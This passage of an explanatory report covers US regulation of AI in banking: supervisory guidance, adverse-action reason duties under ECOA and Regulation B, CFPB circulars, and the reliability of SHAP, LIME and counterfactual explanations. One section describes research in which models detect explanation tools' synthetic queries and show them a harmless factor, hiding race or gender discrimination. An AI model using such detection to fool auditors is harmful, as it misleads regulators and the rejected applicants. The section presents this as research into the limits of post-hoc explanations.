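Banks that use these systems must still obey the law and avoid unsafe or unsound practices. A lender must give a rejected applicant reasons even if a language model recommended the refusal, and sanctions apply to a payment whether a clerk or an AI agent sends it. But the agencies' guidance on managing vendors isn't binding, and they have proposed replacing it. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the new version would rule out supervisory action against a bank solely for not following it.

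The OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to people familiar with the examinations quoted in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies had no rules specific to AI, so they relied on existing frameworks, including model risk management. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the agencies were asking what limits banks place on AI agents, whether banks can trace an agent's decisions, and how banks would shut an agent down. A bank could answer most of these questions without knowing how the underlying model works.

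In April, the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future". The OCC announced that the request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. Such requests impose no duties, but agencies often use them to gather views before deciding whether to write rules. By early December 2026, the agencies had apparently not published this one. In November, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third agency, published a narrower request about examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC asked how examiners could tell unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments.

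On 4 November, the OCC issued instructions for its examiners in a framework called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the federal government's new term for AI. The framework covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out, but creates no new requirements for banks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use of AI by risk. Others include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how far the system acts on its own. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", though a bank may need to adapt them to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question.

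The OCC ranks uses of AI mainly by the harm they could do. In an example described in Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts, even though anyone can read the agent's rules. For agents, the OCC suggests narrow permissions, limits on how fast they can act, and kill switches.

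The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, moved in a similar direction in September, when it published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Arguments over the 2026 change

Before the agencies replaced the old guidance, the trade association for retail banks, CBA (2025), supported its principles but argued that supervisors interpreted and applied them inconsistently, which discouraged banks from adopting AI. When a bank can't predict what its examiner will accept, the safe choice is to keep the old model, even if a new one would make fewer mistakes. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says the 2011 guidance was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new text recognizes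 the risk of not using models.

The old emphasis on design also offered less protection than it seemed to, since a review of the method alone would have missed JPMorgan's spreadsheet error. A detailed text on generative AI written in April 2026 might have been out of date within months. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners can manage without one, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that they already have some of the tools they need.

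Those tools are less useful if examiners can't make banks respond. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that "raise the bar for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism", according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was worried about cyberattacks, but a higher bar would also make it harder for examiners to challenge a bank over a model its staff do not understand.

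Critics can also object to the exclusion of generative and agentic AI. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC's November framework addresses some of these problems, but the agency wrote it for its own examiners. Banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can borrow its ideas, but their examiners do not have to use it.

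The agencies had good reason to stop expecting a theory behind every model, since some models have little theory to examine. It is harder to defend their decision to stop criticizing banks for non-compliance. Comparisons and outcome tests can make up for a lack of understanding only if banks carry them out properly, and a bank that likes its model's results has little incentive to look for faults. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would have required tests and safeguards for any bank using an opaque model. The American agencies recommend many of the same precautions, but a bank that skips them may face no consequences until something goes wrong, and most loans made since April 2026 have not yet had time to default.

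## Reasons for refusing credit in US law

American bank supervisors want a lender's own staff to understand its models, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles rejected applicants to an explanation. The act covers finance companies and online lenders as well as banks, and unlike the supervisors' guidance it has the force of law. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, and a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took over responsibility for them in 2011.

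### What the lender must disclose

A lender must give reasons whenever it takes "adverse action". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that the term covers turning down an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. It must either state its reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low.

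The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender that relies even partly on outside information, such as a credit report, to disclose that it did so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

The key factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. Suppose a lender turns someone down because the loan is too large for their income. The key factors behind their credit score might be high card balances and a short credit history, neither of which led to the refusal. Disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy ECOA, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on Regulation B. It is also not enough for the lender to mention that it consulted a credit report.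 If late payments on the report led to the refusal, the lender has to say so.

### Why Congress wanted reasons

In a 1976 report, a Senate committee called the notice requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation". Two federal appeals courts later reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. Applicants can also test a stated reason. If a lender tells a woman her income is too low but has approved men who earn the same, she can use the letter as evidence against the lender.

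The committee also wanted to educate borrowers. People who knew why a lender had refused them could try to improve their credit, or correct the mistake if the lender had relied on wrong or incomplete information. The committee expected some benefit to competition as well, perhaps because a rejected applicant who knows the reason can look for a lender with different priorities.

These aims call for different explanations. Someone who learns that the lender counted unpaid debts against them can check whether the debts are theirs without knowing much else. To improve their chances of getting credit, they need to know how much would have to change. Detecting discrimination from a single letter is harder still, because the evidence usually lies in how the lender treated other people.

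### What counts as a reason

Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal factor, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The agency's example is "age of automobile". The agency sets no fixed number of reasons, but it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

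A lender does not have to describe "how or why" a factor hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With a traditional scorecard, most people can guess whether a factor was too high or too low, but with an opaque model they may guess wrong. In the earlier example, the boosted trees led the bank to refuse an applicant with an income of $60,000 whom it would have accepted at $50,000. If income was a principal reason, the bank could lawfully write only "income", and the applicant would probably conclude that they earned too little.

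When a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. Many lenders use both officers and models, and the commentary covers several combinations. If an applicant passes the model's test but an officer then refuses them, the reasons come from the officer's review. If the model's score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the review, so a bank that sends doubtful cases to a person still has to explain the model's part in the refusal.

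### Two methods and one scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two ways to choose the principal reasons when an applicant scores too low. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed, or below the average for all applicants.

A hypothetical scorecard has three factors, and applicants need at least 74 points to pass. Applicants who use less of their credit card limits get more points for card use.

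| | Income | Credit history | Card use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 5 | **15** | 10 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 28 | 32 | 90 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 10 | 13 | **22** | 45 |

The applicant did worst on credit history when compared with people who just passed, but worst on card use when compared with everyone. The rankings differ because people who barely pass also tend to be heavy card users, so the applicant's 10 points for card use are less unusual in that group.

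Both methods produce the same two reasons but rank them differently, so if the lender gives only one, the stated reason depends on the method. The CFPB accepts either method, as well as any other with "substantially similar" results, which is a loose standard when the two approved methods can disagree. Even though this scorecard can be worked through by hand, there is no single correct reason for the refusal. The reason depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and post-hoc methods such as SHAP require a similar choice.

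The reasons don't tell the applicant how to get a loan, either. Raising their credit history score to the 30 points typical of people who just passed would give them a total of 60, well below the pass mark. Raising their card use score to the 32-point average of all applicants would give them 67, which is still too low. Reaching the all-applicant average on both would give them 80, enough to pass, but the lender doesn't have to tell them that.

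Both methods require each factor to have its own points. Boosted trees have no separate income score to compare with an average. A lender could calculate a substitute, but it would then need to show that the substitute reflected the model's actual decision. The Federal Reserve, which was then responsible for Regulation B, issued the two methods in 1982, when it was reasonable to design them for scorecards of this kind.

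### The CFPB's flexible approach in 2020

The CFPB discussed this problem in a blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, which Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020) dates to 7 July 2020. The agency thought AI might help people whom ordinary credit scores serve badly. By its count, 26 million American adults had no credit record, and another 19 million had too little information on file to be scored by a widely used model. It worried that uncertainty about the rules was slowing lenders' adoption of AI.

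The CFPB argued that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility". Lenders did not have to explain how a factor affected an applicant, and they could give reasons that were not on the official sample forms. This helps a lender that cannot say why certain factors predict default, but only if it knows which factors mattered.

The CFPB acknowledged this by asking for work on three open problems. Lenders needed suitable methods for identifying the principal reasons for a refusal. It was unclear how accurate explanation methods were for deep learning and other complex models. Applicants might also struggle to understand a reason that involved unfamiliar data or an interaction between several factors. The agency invited companies to explore these problems through its product-testing programmes, some of which offered legal protection.

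### Upstart's no-action letter

In 2017, the CFPB gave a no-action letter to Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning for credit decisions. Under the letter, as Upstart (2020) described it, agency staff had no present intention of recommending action under ECOA or Regulation B over the company's automated underwriting model, which used unconventional information such as education and employment history. In return, Upstart sent the agency information about the model every quarter.

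The CFPB replaced this letter with another in 2020, on the condition that Upstart notify it before making significant changes to the model. In April 2022, Upstart gave notice that it wanted to add many new variables, and the CFPB wanted enough time to evaluate them. Upstart then asked to shorten the letter's term, and the agency treated this as a request to end the letter, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

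The agency did so on 8 June. In its order, which Banking Dive quotes, it said that Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" that could not be made with an appropriate level of review. Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022) adds that Upstart thought it needed the changes to keep its models accurate during significant economic change.

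The new variables could have introduced discrimination or made refusals harder to explain, but an outdated model can become less accurate at assessing borrowers when the economy shifts. Because the letter was voluntary, Upstart could give up its legal protection and carry on lending. If advance review had been compulsory, it would have had to keep using the old model while it waited. Any scheme that allows a model to be used only if someone understands it has to deal with this problem, because a company may update the model faster than a reviewer can study it.

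### The circulars on opaque models

By then the CFPB had become less accommodating. Mondaq's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons for Taking Adverse Action* contrasts the welcoming tone of the agency's 2020 post with that of Circular 2022-03. In the circular, the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not permit a lender to use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone credit. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". The agency also added a disclaimer to the 2020 post, calling it an incomplete description of the law.

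In both documents, the agency insisted on accurate reasons. The documents differ mainly on who should bear the uncertainty about whether explanation methods are good enough. In 2020, the agency hoped that lenders would experiment until better methods arrived. In 2022, it told lenders they could not use a model if the methods weren't good enough.

This was about as close as an American regulator came to banning opaque models from a whole line of business, but the CFPB left lenders a way to comply. It noted in a footnote that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, which only approximate the model. Lenders had to be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, and the agency warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. A lender can do some of this validation without understanding the model's internal workings, by running a sensitivity analysis on the factor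 that the explanation identifies as a reason for the denial. The circular therefore required explainability rather than interpretability in the strict sense. The agency did not specify how accurate the approximation had to be or how a lender should measure its accuracy.

Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), issued that September, a lender may not tick the closest reason if it is not the real one. For example, if a model marks an applicant down for frequent overdrafts, the lender may not give "insufficient income" as the reason, even if nothing on the form fits better. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) notes that the agency also ruled out overly broad reasons.

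Little of this was new, since the commentary on the sample forms already warned lenders against ticking the closest factor listed and allowed them to add their own reasons. The circulars mainly ruled out the argument that lenders should get an exception for complicated models.

### What the CFPB withdrew and what remains

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would make compliance less burdensome. It also planned to cut its enforcement to what statutes require, so it saw less need for guidance. It argued that nobody had a strong claim to rely on the documents, since they were generally not binding.

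The agency said that many of its past documents had misread the law, but it did not identify an error in either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and left open reissuing some of the guidance.

A year later, the CFPB did change Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate justification. The agency now holds that ECOA does not authorize such claims. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports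 that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged the rule in federal court in October.

The CFPB left the duty to give reasons, and its commentary on that duty, alone:

| Legal text | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ECOA's duty to give specific reasons | In force |
| Regulation B's requirement that reasons be specific and include the principal ones | In force |
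| Commentary on actual factors and the two scorecard methods | In force |
| Circular 2022-03 on opaque models | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Circular 2023-03 on sample forms | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Regulation B's effects test | Removed in July 2026; under challenge in court |

A lender that cannot give accurate reasons for a refusal still breaks the law, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no excuse. A court would probably still reject that excuse if someone brought a case, since a duty to give the actual reasons means little if a lender can escape it by choosing a model it cannot explain. The CFPB promised not to prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, and pointed out that state authorities, bank supervisors and the Federal Trade Commission have overlapping powers.

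The 2026 changes also weaken the link between reasons and discrimination. "Card use" may be an accurate reason for every refusal even if it excludes far more applicants of one race than another. Under the new rule, using a neutral factor violates Regulation B only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. A refusal letter will seldom reveal that intention. Patterns across many refusals might reveal it, but the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records a further rule of 1 May 2026 that dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

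### Did the duty keep opaque models out of lending?

The requirement to give reasons for refusing credit may have deterred some lenders from using AI models, but the evidence is thin. A lender that abandons a model during development has little reason to announce it, and its applicants will never know that the model existed. In 2020 the CFPB said that uncertainty might be slowing the use of AI in lending, which suggests that the rules had some deterrent effect. But the agency did not name a lender that had held back, either then or in Circular 2022-03. Upstart gave up its no-action letter but kept its model, and the dispute was over the time needed for review rather than an inability to explain refusals.

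The duty more plausibly changed how lenders build their models. A lender that expects to write thousands of refusal letters has good reason to choose factors it can name and to limit how they interact. It might also use a complex model only to check a simple scorecard. These choices make refusals easier to explain, but lenders have other reasons for them, including pressure from bank supervisors and the cost of maintaining a complicated system.

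Lenders can also keep an opaque model and attach a post-hoc explanation to each refusal. Whether this is lawful depends on how accurate the explanation is, which applicants are badly placed to judge. An applicant can check that their credit history is short, but not whether it affected the decision. Finding out requires testing the model, which usually only the lender can do unless a regulator or court gets involved. Applicants are therefore unlikely to complain about a reason that is wrong but plausible.

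## SHAP and LIME as sources of legal explanations

A lender with an opaque model can take the reasons for its refusal letters from LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, or from SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published a year later. Both methods give each input a score, called a feature attribution. In their general form, they feed the model altered versions of an applicant's data and record how the output changes. International guidance cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggests that insurers might deploy complex models on condition that they also deploy such tools.

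US law requires the stated reasons to be accurate. To judge whether an attribution is accurate, one first has to know what it measures.

### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In lending, the players are the factors in an application, and they share the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a reference person. Factor j receives

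φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of factors and S is any set of factors that leaves out j. The sum (Σ) runs over every such set, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output for a hybrid person, who has the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference person's values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when factor j switches from the reference value to the applicant's. The first bracket is a weight. If the factors switch one at a time, it gives the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before j. (An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

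Suppose that a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default for everyone except people who have both a low income and a short credit history, for whom it predicts 40 per cent. The lender refuses an applicant who has both. The reference person has neither, so there are 30 percentage points to share and two possible orders of switching:

| Order of switching | Points due to low income | Points due to short history |
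|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 0 | 30 |
| History, then income | 30 | 0 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | 15 | 15 |

To write its letter, the lender discards factors with negative shares, since those helped the applicant. It then ranks the rest by size and states the top few as reasons. In this example, it would give both reasons.

With 20 factors, there are about a million hybrid people to score, and many credit models have hundreds of factors. Software therefore scores only a sample of the sets of factors, or uses shortcuts that work only for certain models, such as tree-based models.

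### How the reference group changes the reason

If the reference person has a low income but a long credit history, the model gives that person a 10 per cent risk too. Both people then have the same income, so switching it changes nothing. Short history receives all 30 points, and the letter lists one reason instead of two. If the reference person had a short history and a good income, income would receive all 30 points.

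A lender usually averages over many reference people, but the makeup of the group still matters. Suppose it could use either its established borrowers or the people it accepted this year, who include more newcomers to credit. The model predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone in both groups.

| Reference group | Neither problem | Low income only | Short history only | Share for income | Share for history |
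|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established borrowers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 12 points | **18 points** |
| Accepted this year | 60% | 10% | 30% | **18 points** | 12 points |

The leading reason differs between the two rows, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar toy example with two population groups. Changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one factor to another.

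Regulation B does not require a particular group for either scorecards or SHAP, so a lender that uses SHAP can defend more than one choice.

### Filling in the other values

Whoever runs SHAP must also choose how to build the hybrid people. Interventional SHAP takes the missing values from the reference group regardless of the values already fixed, while conditional SHAP takes them only from people who resemble the applicant on the fixed factors.

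Suppose a model receives income and postcode but ignores postcode. It predicts a 30 per cent risk for people on low incomes and 10 per cent for others. Half the population has a low income, and all of them live in a few postcodes where nobody else lives. The average risk is 20 per cent, so the prediction for a low-income applicant is 10 percentage points above average. Interventional SHAP attributes all 10 points to income, whereas conditional SHAP attributes 5 to income and 5 to postcode, because knowing a person's postcode is enough to infer their income and hence the model's prediction.

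Conditional SHAP is a poor fit for a rule that requires lenders to state the factors they "actually considered or scored". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes in its review of earlier work that conditional SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant factors.

Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake but can create impossible applicants. If it replaces an applicant's card balance but not the share of the credit limit in use, the resulting profile may show $9,000 owed on a $10,000 limit and only 20 per cent of the limit in use. The training data contain no such applicant, so the model's output for this profile may mean little.

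One remedy, described in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), is to replace whole blocks of related factors in a passing applicant's record with the refused applicant's values. This keeps the figures within each block consistent, but a large share for the card-debt block does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use. A lender also generally cannot calculate the block's share by adding up the SHAP values of its parts.

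### How LIME works

LIME fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single applicant. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the objective as

arg min over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² πₓ(x′)

Here f is the opaque model, x is the applicant, and g is the simple model that LIME chooses from a class G of linear models. For each altered copy x′ of the applicant, LIME squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies it by πₓ(x′), which is larger for copies closer to the applicant. L is the sum of these weighted errors. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of factors with non-zero weights. "Arg min" means the g that makes the whole expression smallest. The lender then ranks the factors by their weights in g.

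The example with low income and short history has four possible applicants: the actual one, one with a better income, one with a longer history, and one with both. If LIME counts all four equally, each problem gets a weight of 15 points. If it counts the applicants with one change a quarter as much as the actual one, and the applicant with both changes a sixteenth as much, each problem gets 24. These weights add up to 48 points, although there are only 30 to explain, because LIME's weights, unlike SHAP's, need not add up to the amount being explained. If the penalty allows only one factor, the two tie and there is no good reason to choose one over the other.

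According to Slack and colleagues, LIME and SHAP can both be written in this form, but LIME's designers chose the distance measure and penalty by rule of thumb. SHAP's weights come from Shapley's formula.

### Models built to deceive both methods

LIME and SHAP both test a model on made-up applicants, which a dishonest lender can exploit to hide discrimination. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not against the made-up ones LIME and SHAP used.

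Each deceptive model had three parts. One based its decisions only on a sensitive factor, such as race, and another used only a harmless factor. The third, a random forest of 100 trees, classified each record as coming from a real person or an explanation tool, then sent real records to the discriminatory part and artificial ones to the harmless part. The researchers trained these models on 90 per cent of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

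| Dataset | Factor the model used | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Decisions preserved in the attack on SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German credit records | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The middle columns give the share of test cases in which the attack caused a factor other than the sensitive one to rank first. In the credit data, the model based its decisions on gender, but the explanations mostly attributed those decisions to the size of the loan payments relative to income.

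The attack on SHAP was less effective than the attack on LIME, which preserved every decision of the openly discriminatory model. Against SHAP, the deceptive model made the same decision as the discriminatory one in only 75 to 91 per cent of test cases (last column), because the detector mistook some real people for artificial ones. The attack on SHAP also worked less often when the harmless part of the model used two factors, succeeding in 67 per cent of the defendants' cases and 71 per cent of the communities.

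A lender would have to do this on purpose, and an examiner with access to the code could find the detector. Later papers, including *SHLIME* (2025), have looked for ways to prevent such attacks. But a regulator who sees only the explanations cannot safely conclude that a model ignores race or gender.

### Disagreement between honest methods

Explanations can conflict even when nobody is manipulating them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

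The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. They measured how much two explanations agreed on the top factors, their order and their signs. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 factors, than on the Florida defendant data, which has seven. On both, it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. For the network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders.

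In a follow-up study, practitioners chose which of two conflicting explanations to rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose SHAP in about two-thirds of conflicts.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Gradient methods measure the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP measures the effect of moving from a reference person to the applicant, so both can be right about the same model. But a refusal letter does not specify which of these effects its reasons describe.

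Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. The reasons in lenders' letters would then be more consistent, but agreement between methods would be weaker evidence that those reasons are right, because the developers would have trained for it.

### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

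Many people who read "income" on a refusal letter will assume that a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions often cannot support that conclusion. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the factors add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference group's average. It is linear if, when each factor acts separately in the model, a factor's share depends only on its own part of the model.

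The boosted trees in the earlier credit example illustrate the problem. They estimated a 16 per cent risk at an income of $30,000, 7 per cent at $50,000, 9 per cent at $60,000 and 4 per cent at $70,000, and the bank refused anyone above 8 per cent. If an applicant who earns $60,000 is compared with an otherwise identical reference person who earns $30,000, income gets a share of minus 7 points and seems to have helped the applicant. Yet the bank would have approved the same applicant at $50,000. If the reference person earns $50,000 instead, income gets plus 2 points and becomes a reason for refusal. Neither figure shows that both a lower and a higher income would have led to approval.

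The theorem generalizes this. Someone who has only the attribution may want to know whether raising a factor slightly would raise or lower the applicant's score. If the model could be any member of a rich enough class, such as neural networks, then every attribution can come from one model in which the score would rise and another in which it would fall. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how the model treats people far from the applicant. In the worst case, inferring the direction of the change from the attribution is no more accurate than a coin toss.

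The researchers also tested real networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked the effect of changing a factor by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because they measure the network's behaviour for inputs close to the applicant's.

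They propose querying the model directly instead. For a smooth model with ten factors, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would find more than 90 per cent of the factors the output is sensitive to, with no false positives. A lender could run that many queries in seconds.

The theorem does not rule out attribution in credit letters. It concerns what would happen if a factor changed, whereas Regulation B requires lenders to give only the factors behind a refusal. The theorem also assumes that the lender knows little about the shape of its model. With a monotonicity constraint on income, the applicant can at least be sure that earning more won't raise their estimated risk.

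### A trial on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant test, a study by the non-profit research group FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school. Seven technology companies applied their own explanation tools to the same set of credit models, and the researchers added several open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The credit data came from a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

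Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers used indirect tests. They checked whether applicants similar to a refused person on the named factors were also likely to be refused. They also measured how far the predicted risk fell when they improved the named factors, compared with improving random factors or ones closely correlated with those named.

Some tools passed both tests, even on complex models, but others did no better than random selection. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models. The better tools also tended to agree, especially once the researchers grouped related factors. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another might identify payments 90 days late, but both fall under mortgage delinquency.

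These results look more encouraging than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, partly because the tests were easier. The researchers changed the factors in a direction they already knew to be favourable, so the tools did not have to identify that direction. Credit data may also suit attribution better than most data, since lenders usually know whether a higher value for a factor helps or hurts an applicant.

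The trial did not cover the refusal letter. The credit bureau had masked the descriptions of some factors, so the researchers could not test how well a lender would translate them into reasons. They also could not say that any tool had found the most important factors, only that it had performed better than the alternatives. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's philanthropic centre.

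Grouping helps in theory too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single factors can fail even for very simple models when some factors are correlated, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. In a refusal letter, though, grouping can make the stated reason less informative. "Mortgage delinquency" may still be specific enough, but a broad label such as "credit record" could be very reliable and give the applicant almost no information.

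### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are useful when the people who give them and the people who ask for them have the same interests, but fail when those interests conflict. A developer who uses SHAP to find a bug wants an accurate explanation, but a bank that explains a refusal may prefer a reason that nobody will challenge.

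Their argument depends on how many choices the bank controls: the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. On one medical dataset, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction for 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. A bank could choose among equally accurate models partly for the reasons they produce. An outsider would find it harder to object to a reasonable choice that happened to suit the bank than to a faulty calculation.

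They argue that giving an examiner access to the model does not make the explanations useful, because an examiner who can query the model can test it directly for discrimination and does not need the bank's explanation. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give the bank this much discretion, it should forbid opaque models for this purpose and require interpretable ones.

A lender can answer that Regulation B requires only the principal factors, which is much less than a full account of the decision. The lender could fix one reference group in advance, record why it chose that group and apply it to everyone. It could then check each letter by setting the named factors to passing values and confirming that this lowers the predicted risk more than doing the same with randomly chosen factors. This would stop the lender from picking a convenient reason case by case, though it could still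 pick a convenient reference group at the start.

These checks also require choices. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that shares can add up exactly and still rest on the wrong reference group. Tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, can also conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

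Tests of an explanation can disagree, as in the example of low income and short history. Suppose the letter names only income. The comprehensiveness test removes the named factor and measures how far the score moves. With a good income, the risk falls from 40 to 10 per cent, so the letter does as well as possible on this test. The sufficiency test keeps the named factor and removes everything else. Low income alone gives a risk of 10 per cent, so the letter accounts for none of the extra risk and fails.

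Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can narrow the choice. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons by their average Shapley contribution. The form of the notice and the purposes of disclosure supported some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

The lender's answer is convincing for the narrow duty to name factors. The two scorecard methods in the official commentary can also rank the same reasons differently, and regulators have tolerated this since 1982. Bordt and colleagues are right that the lender has too much discretion, but a regulator could remove much of it by specifying the reference group and the tests.

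### Counterfactuals and interpretable models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, without dividing the score among the inputs. In the running example, the lender could write that the applicant would have passed with a higher income, or with a longer credit history. Both statements are true, and anyone who can query the model can check them.

There are usually too many counterfactual explanations for each decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German credit data, so a lender can again choose the one it likes. The explanations also depend heavily on the model. Fewer than half of those that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression, even when both models had made the same decision. If a lender replaces its model during the year an applicant spends following the advice, the advice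 may no longer work.

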